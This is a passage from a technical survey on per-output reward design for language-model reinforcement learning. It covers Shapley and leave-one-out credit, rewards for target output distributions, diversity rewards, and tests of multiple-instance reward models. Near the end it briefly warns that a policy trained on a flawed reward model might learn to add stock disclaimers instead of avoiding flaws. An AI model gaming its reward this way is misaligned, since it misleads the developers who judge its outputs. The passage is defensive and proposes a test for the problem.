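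*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms the Shapley result for this score without mentioning Shapley values. Its method divides a reward of 1 equally among the correct outputs, which gives each its Shapley credit. The paper proves that the average update is the gradient of the sum of pass@$k$/$k$ over $k$ from 1 to the number of outputs. As the number of outputs grows, this approaches the gradient of the log of the success rate, the gradient used in ordinary maximum-likelihood training. The paper reports that, on maths problems with a perfect checker, extra attempts were up to 20 times as efficient as with GRPO.

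GRPO's mean subtraction changes these objectives. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that subtracting the mean leave-one-out credit trains the policy for sets of $m-1$ outputs instead of $m$. Subtracting the mean Shapley credit, $v(Y)/m$, likewise removes the last term of the Shapley gradient, $\nabla_\theta V_m/m$, which trains for sets of $m$ outputs. With two outputs, only $V_1$, the objective for single outputs, remains under either rule, so a diversity score has no effect. A developer can avoid this by adding the credit after GRPO has subtracted the mean of the ordinary rewards.

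### Copies that mask each other

The SPIRAL paper points out that leave-one-out credit can undervalue outputs that duplicate each other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "mutual masking" and uses Shapley values instead.

Leave-one-out training still gives the correct average update for sets of $m$ outputs, but many sets produce no update. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that when a set succeeds by containing at least one correct output, leave-one-out credit is zero unless exactly one output is correct. With eight outputs and a 50% success rate, only 3% of sets have exactly one correct output.

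Chen and colleagues score a set by the logarithm of a determinant, which grows faster when correct solutions differ than when they repeat each other. Wrong solutions add nothing. Suppose three solutions are correct, two of them are identical, and the third has nothing in common with either. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, the leave-one-out contributions are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.69, and the Shapley values are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.69. The method then rescales the Shapley values to add up to the number of correct solutions, which gives rewards of 0.92, 0.92 and 1.16. Because the rescaling factor depends on the whole group, training no longer follows the sum of $V_k/k$ exactly.

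With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 46.9% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, 8.0 points higher than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 35.3%, compared with 32.9% for a method that adds a diversity term to the reward.

### Leave-one-out credit for variety

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, an ICML conference paper, use leave-one-out credit to keep a model's solutions varied. A separate network turns each solution into an embedding, and the program measures how similar the embeddings are. If $\bar k_i$ is output $i$'s average similarity to the others, the set's diversity score is

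$$D(Y) = -\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log(1+\bar k_i)$$

The score is 0 when the outputs have nothing in common and −0.69 when they are identical. Suppose a set contains A, a copy of A, and B, where the two copies have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to B. The set scores −0.27. Removing either copy raises the score to 0, and removing B lowers it to −0.69. Each output's credit is the full set's score minus the score without that output, so the copies get −0.27 each and B gets +0.42. The copies' credit is negative because $D$ is an average, which a redundant output can lower. Li and colleagues prove that an output's credit always falls when it becomes more similar to any other output in the set.

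The program multiplies this credit by a constant and adds it to the usual advantage after GRPO's mean subtraction, so the diversity objective keeps its full set size. The credit does not depend on correctness. In a group where every answer is wrong, the usual advantages are all zero, so training favours the most unusual wrong answers.

The experiments used six outputs per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, with one attempt per problem. GSPO, like DAPO, is a variant of GRPO.

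| Training algorithm | Without diversity credit | With diversity credit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| GSPO | 48.4% | 51.1% |
| DAPO | 51.7% | 53.8% |

A second test trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with several possible solutions. With seven outputs per prompt in training, the model found at least two different correct answers for 415 puzzles, up from 351. On those puzzles, the average number of distinct answers rose from 2.3 to 3.5. These comparisons support adding a diversity credit, but they don't show whether leave-one-out credit works better than Shapley credit for the same score.

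### Shapley credit for the best of several suggestions

*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write four suggestions in one response. The response's score is that of its best suggestion, and ordinary GRPO gives every suggestion that score.

For this type of score, the Shapley values have a simple formula. Sort the suggestions from best to worst, call their scores $R_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge R_{(m)}$, and set $R_{(m+1)} = 0$. Then

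$$\phi_{(j)} = \sum_{k=j}^{m}\frac{R_{(k)}-R_{(k+1)}}{k}$$

The suggestions that reach each step in quality share the points for that step equally. If three suggestions score 5, 4 and 3, all three share the first 3 points, the best two share the next point, and the best one gets the last. Their Shapley values are therefore 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Leave-one-out credit would be 1, 0 and 0. The program multiplies the Shapley values by the number of suggestions, giving rewards of 7.5, 4.5 and 3 instead of the 5, 5 and 5 that GRPO would give. If suggestions are simply right or wrong, each right one gets the number of suggestions divided by the number of right ones, and wrong ones get nothing. Any reasoning the model writes before the suggestions keeps the response's own score.

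Ai and colleagues tested the method on paper summaries, programming problems and film recommendations, using an 8-billion-parameter model. They also tried a rule that rewards only the best suggestion.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Winner-takes-all | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Programming (share solved) | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
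| Films, with viewing history (0 to 5) | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without viewing history (0 to 5) | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

Winner-takes-all, which concentrates credit on the best suggestion, did worse on every task than sharing the score. With viewing history, the Shapley version levelled off after about 160 training steps, while GRPO took about 240.

The GRPO baseline was weaker than usual, though, because the model wrote only one response per prompt, which left no group mean to subtract. GRPO made every suggestion in a successful response more likely, including the useless ones. Sampling several responses and comparing their scores would reduce this problem without Shapley values. The summary test also had only 100 papers, so a gain of 0.014 over GRPO is weak evidence.

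### When every subset needs its own score

*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a search advertising system in which there is no formula for the Shapley values. A language model rewrites each user's query in five ways. Each rewrite retrieves some adverts, and the system merges them, ranks them and runs an auction. Only the result for the full set of rewrites is available as a reward.

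It would be cheaper to score the rewrites alone and with one missing, then calculate the Shapley values from those scores. Cheng and colleagues prove that this generally can't work for four or more items. Take a subset $T$ that has at least two members and leaves out at least two items. Its score does not appear among the scores of single items, the scores with one item missing, or the score of the full set. If $v(T)$ changes by $\delta$, the Shapley value of each member of $T$ changes by

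$$\frac{(|T|-1)!\,(m-|T|)!}{m!}\,\delta$$

Computing Shapley values for four items takes more than the scores of the single items, the sets with one item missing, and the full set. With items $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, raising the score of $\{a,b\}$ by 1.2 changes none of those scores, but it raises the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ by 0.1 each and lowers those of $c$ and $d$ by 0.1 each. With three items, those scores are enough because they cover every nonempty subset.

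For five rewrites, the exact calculation needs the scores of all 31 non-empty subsets, while either simpler rule needs six scores, including the full set's. To limit the computation for the exact method, the program retrieves the adverts for each rewrite once and stores them. It then merges the stored results for each subset and scores them with a fixed evaluator instead of running 31 auctions. Finally, it subtracts the set's average credit from each rewrite's credit, limits the size of the differences, and adds them to the advantage of the whole response.

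Cheng and colleagues also replayed the auction for every subset on 1,200 requests. For 64.4% of pairs, the two rewrites together were worth less than the sum of their separate values, so the score was far from additive. They then trained policies with three credit rules, five times each, and replayed the auction on 1,000 new requests. The average value of the adverts was 66.7 with Shapley credit, 55.0 when each rewrite was scored alone, and 43.3 with broadcasting. The model scored 60.3 before this training, so scoring rewrites alone and broadcasting both made it worse. They did not train a policy with leave-one-out credit.

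In a week-long test on 10% of the service's traffic, the Shapley-trained model raised the main measure of advertiser value by 3.51% over the existing system. That test can't separate the effect of the credit rule from the effects of the other changes.

The evidence that the credits themselves are more accurate is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared the evaluator's credits with Shapley values from the replayed auctions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical.

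| Credit rule | Evaluator used in training | Evaluator that re-ranks every subset |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.424 | 0.601 |
| Alone | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.227 | 0.280 |

With the second evaluator, scoring each rewrite alone did as well as calculating Shapley values, even though the reference values were Shapley values. A developer should therefore check whether the extra scores needed for Shapley values help with their own evaluator before relying on them.

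### Cost and random orders

Exact Shapley values require a score for every non-empty subset of the outputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added output. Eight outputs take 255 scores and sixteen take 65,535. The usual alternative is to sample random orders of the outputs and average how much each output adds to the score. One order of sixteen outputs takes sixteen scores, so 25 orders take at most 400. In the first example, A's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average over 25 orders has a standard error of 0.1. Chen and colleagues calculate exact values for groups of up to eight outputs and sample orders for larger groups.

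For training, a single order can be enough. Independent outputs are already in random order, so the program can add them to the set one at a time and credit each with the resulting increase in the score. On average, this gives the same update as exact Shapley values. It requires only $m$ scores, one fewer than leave-one-out credit. However, the credits are noisier than exact Shapley values, and the average updates no longer match if the program divides the credits by their standard deviation.

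*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) also reduces the number of scores needed. It divides credit among the phrases of one search query and scores only groups of neighbouring phrases, so the number of scores grows in proportion to the length of the query. This suits text, where neighbouring phrases belong together, but random orders suit separate outputs better because they have no natural neighbours.

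Some methods described as Shapley credit skip the averaging. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents each worker agent's credit as an approximate Shapley value but calculates it as the score with the agent minus the score without it. This is leave-one-out credit, so developers should check a method's formula before assuming which objective it follows.

### Judges that score unfamiliar subsets

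Re-scoring subsets assumes that the judge is as reliable on them as on full sets. Nath and colleagues point out that standard preference reward models can't score incomplete responses, and a judge calibrated only on sets of five may have similar trouble with sets of two.

A judge that simply gives smaller sets lower scores does no harm, because this changes every output's credit by the same amount. Errors that depend on which output is missing are more serious. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison with replayed auctions, the evaluator's estimates of what a rewrite adds to an empty set had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the true values, but its estimates of what a rewrite adds to the other four had a similarity of only 0.13. Leave-one-out credit depends entirely on the second kind of estimate, which may explain its poor result in the table. The evaluator was least reliable on the large sets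 in this comparison, so a judge familiar with full sets may still misjudge the differences between them.

Random errors in the scores also affect each output's credit. If every score has independent noise of variance $s$, an output's credit in a set of five has variance $s$ when the output is scored alone, $2s$ with leave-one-out and $0.17s$ with exact Shapley values. But the Shapley calculation uses 31 scores. Scoring each output alone six times uses 30 and also reduces the variance to $0.17s$. When the set's score is close to additive, repeatedly scoring outputs alone is therefore just as accurate as computing Shapley values and takes about as many scores.

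A developer who doesn't trust the judge on smaller sets can replace an output with a new sample instead of removing it, as with the counterfactual baseline above. The judge then scores only sets of the usual size, but each comparison is noisier unless the developer averages over several replacements.

### Items written together

The derivation for $V_k$ requires independent outputs. When a model writes several items in one response, each item can influence the later ones, and removing it from the finished text doesn't undo that influence.

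Suppose a model writes two solutions to a problem, and the pair scores 1 if either is correct. The first solution fails but reveals a mistake, which the model avoids in the second. Removing the first solution leaves a correct answer, so its leave-one-out credit is 0. But if the model would have been right only 30% of the time without the first attempt, that attempt raised the expected score by 0.7. Shapley values have the same fault because they also re-score parts of the finished text. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their credits ignore the effect of early rewrites on later ones, and they don't present their training update as an unbiased gradient. This limit also applies to the four suggestions in Ai and colleagues' experiments.

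*COSAC* (2026) argues that when agents act in turn, an agent's credit must include the changes it causes in later agents' choices. One solution is to generate the later items again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a pair of agents in which one writes out its thinking and the other solves the problem. The solver also answers without seeing the first agent's text, and the method subtracts that answer's score from the joint score. The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the first agent wrote, so the average gradient stays correct. Each comparison requires an extra answer.

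A cheaper solution is to give item $i$ the score of the full list minus the score of the items before it:

$$v(a_1,\dots,a_m)-v(a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The earlier items don't depend on item $i$, so this also leaves the average gradient correct, and it requires no new text. Early items get noisier credit because their rewards include random variation from all the later items. The rule is close to Wolpert and Tumer's original idea. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines one version of the wonderful life utility by removing an agent's action and everything it affected. When a model writes a list from start to finish, that can include every later item.

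## Targets for the distribution of outputs

When a judge asks for half of the answers to recommend A and half to recommend B, the developer knows the target split and can reward each output according to whether its recommendation is currently too common or too rare, without re-scoring subsets. Unless the developer also penalises distance from a reference model, this reward has to change during training, because no fixed reward makes an even split the only best policy.

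### Rewarding what reduces the distance

Let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that the policy's output has outcome $o$, and let $q(o)$ be the target. The developer picks a measure $D$ of the distance between them and rewards each outcome by how fast the distance falls when the policy produces slightly more of it:

$$r(o) = -\frac{\partial D}{\partial \pi(o)}$$

By the chain rule, the policy gradient with this reward points straight down the distance:

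$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(o)\big] = -\sum_o \frac{\partial D}{\partial\pi(o)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(o) = -\nabla_\theta D$$

Making one outcome more likely makes the others less likely, so the net effect is this reward minus the policy's average reward. Statisticians call the corresponding change in $D$ the influence function. The table gives the net rewards when the policy answers A 80% of the time and the target is an even split.

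| Distance | Reward before subtracting the average | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sum(\pi-q)^2$ | $2(q-\pi)$ | −0.24 | +0.96 |
| $\sum\lvert\pi-q\rvert$ | $+1$ if too rare, $-1$ if too common | −0.40 | +1.60 |
| $\sum\pi\log(\pi/q)$ | $\log(q/\pi)$ | −0.28 | +1.11 |
| $\sum q\log(q/\pi)$ | $q/\pi$ | −0.38 | +1.50 |

All four distances favour B, but the squared distance is the easiest to use with few samples. Its reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so replacing them with sample frequencies gives the right value on average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ratio in the last row. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so the policy ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This ratio is very noisy for rare outcomes when the probabilities are estimated from sample frequencies.

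### The witness advantage

Arabi and colleagues derive the squared-distance reward from the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest gap between a test function's average under the policy and its average under the target, over all test functions of limited size. The function that achieves the largest gap is the witness function. If two outputs count as similar only when their outcomes are identical, the witness function is proportional to $\pi - q$. The witness advantage estimates its negative from the group:

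$$A_i = 2\big(q(o_i)-\hat p_{-i}(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat p_{-i}(o_i)$ is the frequency of output $i$'s outcome among the other outputs. For example, four of five outputs might have answer A and one answer B, with a target of 50% each. For each A, three of the other four outputs are also A, so its reward is $2(0.5-0.75) = -0.5$. For the B, none of the other four is B, so its reward is $2(0.5-0) = 1$. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of −0.2, which leaves −0.3 for each A and +1.2 for the B.

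Counting the output itself would bias the reward, because the other four outputs would count for only four fifths of their proper weight and the penalty for a common outcome would be too small. Training would then converge to a policy more concentrated than the target. The output's match with itself adds the same constant to every frequency, which has no effect on average.

GRPO's mean subtraction adds a bias in the same direction. The mean includes the other outputs' rewards, and those depend on output $i$ because it is in their counts. Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update becomes

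$$-\frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\sum_o(\pi(o)-q(o))^2+\frac1G\,\nabla_\theta\sum_o\pi(o)^2$$

The second term raises the chance that two outputs match. With a target of 60% A and groups of five, training therefore pushes toward 63.3% A if the frequencies leave out the output being scored, or 66.7% if they include it. With groups of 64 and the output left out, it pushes toward 60.2%. In groups of two, the frequencies cancel and training pushes toward 100% A. For groups of three or more, multiplying $\hat p_{-i}$ by $(G-1)/(G-2)$ removes the bias.

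The developer should also turn off GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When a group contains only two outcomes, this division keeps the direction of the mismatch between the group and the target but removes its size. For example, in a group of four As and one B, each A gets an advantage of −0.5 and the B gets +2 whether the target is 50% A or 70% A, even though the group's 80% A is much closer to the second target.

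### Results on stated distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 80 prompts, each with a description of a distribution and a request for one draw from it. The prompts covered biased coins and four families of distributions over whole numbers. Training used groups of 64 and took about one hour on one GPU.

They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They then subtracted the distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws, so a perfect sampler has an excess error of zero. The table gives median excess errors and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The first two rows leave out Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes.

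| Measure | Before training | Witness advantage | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on training distributions | 0.477 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| Error on the same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
| Error on five new families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 58.3% | 48.2% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 52.8% | 28.1% |

Supervised training fits the stated probabilities directly, and it was more accurate on familiar families. It also damaged general ability, but this may be because the researchers used a learning rate five times higher than for the witness advantage, applied no penalty for moving away from the original model, and did not tune the method to preserve other skills. When the possible outcomes are short enough to list, a gentler version of supervised training is worth trying first.

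The improvement on new families was uneven. Error fell from 0.606 to 0.139 on one family but rose slightly on another, from 0.615 to 0.623. The pooled median can also be misleading. In a separate comparison, whose training prompts listed the valid outcomes, a model trained on a single distribution had a lower pooled median error on the new families (0.397) than one trained on all 80 (0.447). But the model trained on one distribution got worse on two of the five families, while the model trained on all 80 improved on every family.

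In another experiment, the prompts gave the share of people in a country who chose each answer to an opinion question. Error on questions held out of training fell from 0.26 to 0.03. On a related task about the book preferences of demographic groups, which the model never trained on, error fell from 0.48 to 0.15. This time the model's MMLU score dropped by 2.1 points, more than chance would explain.

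### Shared scores, signs and plain variety

Arabi and colleagues also tried three simpler rewards. One was the shared score mentioned earlier, which rates every output by its subgroup's distance from the target, with four subgroups of 64 per prompt. On the training distributions outside the Zipf family, the median error was 0.55 both before and after training (before subtracting a perfect sampler's distance). On the new families, the shared score reduced error by 25% to 31%, depending on the subgroup size, compared with 34% to 39% for the witness advantage, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

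A shared score also has a slightly wrong objective, because it measures how far a finite sample is from the target, rather than how far the policy is. Suppose the target gives one outcome 90% and divides the rest equally among 64 rare outcomes. In samples of 64, a policy that matches the target exactly has an average distance of 0.106, while a policy that always gives the common outcome has a distance of 0.100. The second policy therefore scores better, even though it never produces the rare outcomes.

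The sign-only reward gives +1 to an outcome that is too rare among the other outputs and −1 to one that is too common. Outside the Zipf family, it did about as well as the witness advantage, with a median error of 0.151 compared with 0.132. On Zipf distributions, its error ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage.

A rare outcome's target probability can be smaller than one output's share of the group. If an outcome should occur once in 1,000 draws and the group has 64 outputs, one other occurrence is too many. The sign is +1 when none of the other outputs has the outcome and −1 otherwise, so it contains no information about the target. Its average stays positive until the policy produces the outcome 1.1% of the time, which is eleven times the target. The witness advantage is +0.002 when no other output has the outcome and −0.030 when one does, and these average to about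 zero at the right frequency.

The third reward was a bonus for randomness, regardless of the target. It raised the excess error on the training distributions from 0.477 to 0.663. Some targets, such as a coin that should land heads once in 200 flips, require less variety than the model already has.

### Noise in small groups

A policy that splits evenly between A and B produces a 4–1 split in about 31% of groups of five. In each of those groups, the witness advantage pushes a correct policy away from its target. The errors average out, but this policy's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 in groups of five, compared with 0.13 in groups of 64.

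Many small groups can work as well as a few large ones. Arabi and colleagues kept the total at 256 outputs per training step and varied the group size. Error on the new families fell by 39% with groups of eight and by 31% with a single group of 256, a difference within the noise. Smaller groups let each step cover more prompts, so errors from different groups offset each other. But the bias from mean subtraction doesn't average out. It can shift the result by up to 0.17 in total variation distance with groups of eight, compared with 0.016 with groups of 64.

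Human judges face the same noise. A reviewer who sees four As and one B has little evidence that the policy is uneven, so they should report the counts instead of a verdict. The developer can then pool the counts over many groups.

### When a fixed reward is enough

A KL penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$ makes some mixed targets reachable with fixed rewards. With penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy has the same form as the best distribution over groups in the derivation of multi-sample DPO:

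$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. The developer can therefore choose a target $q$ and solve for the reward, which is $\beta\log(q/\pi_0)$ plus any constant. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this form to exactly recover a chosen mixture of two groups of outputs. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

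If the reference model answers A 80% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, B needs a reward 0.139 higher than A's for an even split. The same rewards miss the target when either number changes:

| Reference model's share of A | Penalty strength | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 67% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 27% |

The reference model's output distribution differs between prompts, so each prompt needs its own reward gap. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also rescale the gap, with much the same effect as changing $\beta$.

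When the reward is already designed to produce the target distribution, the penalty pulls the policy away from it. Arabi and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.02. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the best compromise between the squared distance and this penalty gives heads about 2.7% of the time. The trained model produced heads 4.1% of the time, so the penalty may explain much of the remaining error.

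### Fixed weights on features

For long texts, a developer usually has targets for a few features and not for every possible text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution that meets such targets while staying as close as possible to the original model $a$. If $\phi_i(x)$ is 1 when text $x$ has feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, the solution takes the form

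$$p(x)\propto a(x)\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)}$$

In the main test, 7.4% of the biographies a model wrote were about women, and the target was 50%. Meeting it requires $\lambda = \log(0.926/0.074) = 2.53$, which makes each biography of a woman 12.5 times as likely relative to the others. With several features, the $\lambda$s affect each other, so the program has to fit them together. It samples texts from the original model, weights each by $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)}$, and adjusts the $\lambda$s until the weighted share of texts with each feature matches its target.

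The policy then has to learn to sample from $p$. Using $p(x)$ itself as the reward fails because the best policy would produce only the most probable text. In one test of this reward, where the texts had to sound very positive, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence. Khalifa and colleagues instead divide $p(x)$, up to a constant, by the probability of the text under the model that generated it. When that model is the current policy, the result is the ratio in the last row of the first table. The feature weights stay fixed, but a text's reward falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce it.

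| Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | about 36% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | about 20% |
| Art | 40% | about 10% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The first row comes from one training run and the other four from another. The shares moved toward their targets, but the largest increases fell well short of them. The weights define the right distribution, and the shortfall arose in training the policy to match it.

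A developer could also use the weights in ordinary training with a KL penalty by giving each biography of a woman a fixed reward of $\beta\lambda$. But a weight fitted to one prompt doesn't suit another. If the model already wrote about women 40% of the time for a different prompt, the same weight would raise that share to 89%.

### Equal shares: GAPO

Many requests, such as "name a city", have a list of acceptable answers and no reason to prefer one. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, designed a method called GAPO for this case. If there are $L$ valid answers and output $i$'s answer makes up a share $f_i$ of the valid outputs in the group, its reward is

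$$r_i = 1-\Big(f_i-\frac1L\Big)$$

Invalid answers get −1. In the group with four As and one B, each A gets 0.7 and B gets 1.3. GAPO includes the output being scored in its counts. This matters less here than with an uneven target, because the bias towards common outcomes vanishes when all the shares are equal, but the formula can't handle an uneven target.

The researchers trained two models to pick one item from a list. They tested them on ten new lists of eight items and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence of their picks from equal shares, which is 0 for a perfect match. Training reduced the divergence from 0.43 to 0.06 for a 32-billion-parameter model. When they asked this model 500 times for an item from an open category, such as cities or celebrities, it gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24 before training. All ten haikus in a sample opened with cherry blossoms before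 training, and three did afterwards.

General ability changed little overall. On a sample of about 200 school maths problems, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching. The trained model may therefore have become less consistent in its formatting.

### Free-form text

Two stories are almost never identical, so counting exact matches would make every story look rare. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, instead use a language model to label each story's genre, style and tone, and then count the labels. They reward stories whose label counts are close to an even spread. They also reward names of characters and places that appear in few other stories in the group. Their method scored more than 9% higher on average on measures of diversity than the alternatives.

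Their label reward measures how far a count is from its ideal, but not whether it is too high or too low. With eight stories and three tones, the ideal counts are 3, 3 and 2. If a group has four neutral stories, three sombre ones and one humorous one, the formula gives each neutral story 0.8, each sombre story 1 and the humorous story 0.8. The humorous story's reward is below the mean of 0.875, so training on this group makes the rarest tone less likely. The witness advantage would give the humorous story the highest reward.

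Labelling errors can also shift the effective target. The model's labels agreed with people's 89.9% of the time, close to the 91.6% agreement between people. Suppose 10% of stories should be humorous, and the labeller mislabels 10% of humorous stories and 10% of the rest. A policy that never writes a humorous story then appears to meet the target exactly, because a tenth of its stories are wrongly labelled humorous. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for this by aiming for 18% humorous labels.

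The other solution is to measure similarity. With a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, and $M$ example texts $z_m$ that represent the target, the witness advantage becomes

$$A_i = 2\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}k(y_i,z_m)-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}k(y_i,y_j)\Big)$$

An output with an average similarity of 0.5 to the examples and 0.8 to the rest of the group gets −0.6. One with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 gets +0.6. Arabi and colleagues suggest this extension but have tested only outcomes that can be listed. A developer who wants variety but no particular mix needs no examples and can use the similarity-based credits of Li and colleagues or Ye and colleagues.

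What counts as variety depends on the similarity measure. *Creative Priming* (2026) trains models with two measures. One is the average distance between a response's embedding and those of the others in its group, and the other is a classifier trained to sort responses into sets of equivalent responses. The classifier may be better at recognising the same idea in different words.

Both solutions need a separate check on quality. Gibberish that resembles neither the examples nor the group gets a kernel reward of 0, which is higher than the reward for a good story of an overused kind. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore add the diversity reward only when a story passes a quality threshold. A story below the threshold gets only its quality score, so training can still improve such stories.

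### Who sets the target

These methods provide no way to check whether a target is right. In Arabi and colleagues' opinion experiment, the targets came from survey data. Khalifa and colleagues chose their 50% and 40% figures themselves, and GAPO is based on the assumption that all valid answers deserve equal shares. A survey target makes sense for simulating respondents, but if 30% of people hold a false belief, a model that answers factual questions should not repeat it 30% of the time.

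An equal split also depends on the choice of categories. If a nine-genre list counts crime and thrillers separately, the two together get 2/9 of the stories. Merging them into one genre lowers their share to 1/8.

The target should also specify which prompts it covers. A model could meet a 50% target for women across all biographies by writing only about female artists and male scientists. Khalifa and colleagues trained separate models for four professions, each with its own 50% target, and the resulting shares of women ranged from 28.8% in science to 37.7% in business. Setting separate targets prevents such imbalances between prompts, but requires someone to decide the right mix for every prompt.

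## Testing the per-output rewards before and during training

A reward model can correctly predict the verdict on every set and still rank the outputs within a set at random, and the training loss won't show it. Five tests can catch most such errors before reinforcement learning starts. Two need only a program, and the other three need labels on some single outputs or extra verdicts from the judge.

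### Plant known scores

The developer keeps the real outputs and the planned sets but replaces each output's unknown quality with a known score. For example, a program can score every answer that contains a date as 1 and every other answer as 0, then use the assumed rule to generate the set verdicts from these scores. The developer fits the reward model to these verdicts and compares its scores with the known ones. *milearn* (2025), a paper on a software package for multiple-instance learning, uses synthetic sets with known key items for the same purpose.

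If the method doesn't recover the planted scores even without noise, the code is wrong or the sets don't determine the scores. If it recovers them without noise but not after the program flips 10% of the verdicts, the developer needs more verdicts. Success shows only that the method works when the rule is right, and it is weak evidence if the planted quality is much easier to detect than the real one.

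Planted data also has a known best possible result. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, generated sets of 15 to 45 items in which three neighbouring items carried the signal. They calculated the best possible predictor and compared trained models with it by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive above a random negative (0.5 is guessing). After training on 10,000 sets, models with maximum, mean or attention pooling were at least 0.04 below the best possible AUC. TransMIL, a transformer designed to use relations between items, was at least 0.03 below. It came close to the best possible AUC when Harvey and colleagues set its weights by hand, so it could represent the solution but didn't learn it in training.

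### Break the rule on purpose

Next, the developer generates verdicts by a different rule and checks whether the fit gets worse, which it may not. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are copies, $c$ is different, and the judge counts distinct ideas. The pairs $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ then score 1, 2 and 2. An additive model fits these scores exactly with $a = b = 0.5$ and $c = 1.5$, because the three pair scores can always determine three values. Scoring all three outputs together exposes the error, since the model predicts 2.5 and the judge counts 2. The held-out verdicts should therefore include sets of a different size from those used for fitting.

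Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built tests of this kind for the rule that a set is positive if and only if it contains a positive item. In the basic test, a conspicuous marker item appears in every negative training set and no positive one. A model can fit the training labels by detecting positive items or by labeling a set positive whenever the marker is missing, which the rule forbids. In the test data, the marker appears in the positive sets instead. A model that follows the rule is unaffected, but one that relies on the marker gets the labels backwards.

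| Model | AUC in training | AUC in the test |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net, which takes the maximum of item scores | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL, which infers a label for each item | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Graph network | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| SIL, which ignores the rule by design | 1.000 | 0.998 |

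Four popular neural models learned the training data perfectly but got the test data exactly backwards, and the Hopfield network didn't learn either set. SIL passed although it doesn't enforce the rule, so Raff and Holt warn that passing doesn't prove that a model enforces it.

A developer can run this test by adding a stock disclaimer to one answer in every clean batch. If the model fails, a policy trained on its scores might learn to add disclaimers instead of avoiding flaws.

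*A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures to a shared design, in which the models first combine the items into one vector and then apply an unrestricted classifier that can treat a missing item as evidence. The paper reports the same fault in many later models. Its own model checks the combined vector for matches with learned "positive" concepts and uses only the strongest match, so, apart from noise, a missing item can't count as evidence for a positive label.

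### Label some single outputs

In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) explain Raff and Holt's results theoretically. They prove that a method that pools embeddings can't guarantee correct labels for single items, even if it learns to label sets. They also tested labels for both sets and single items on synthetic data.

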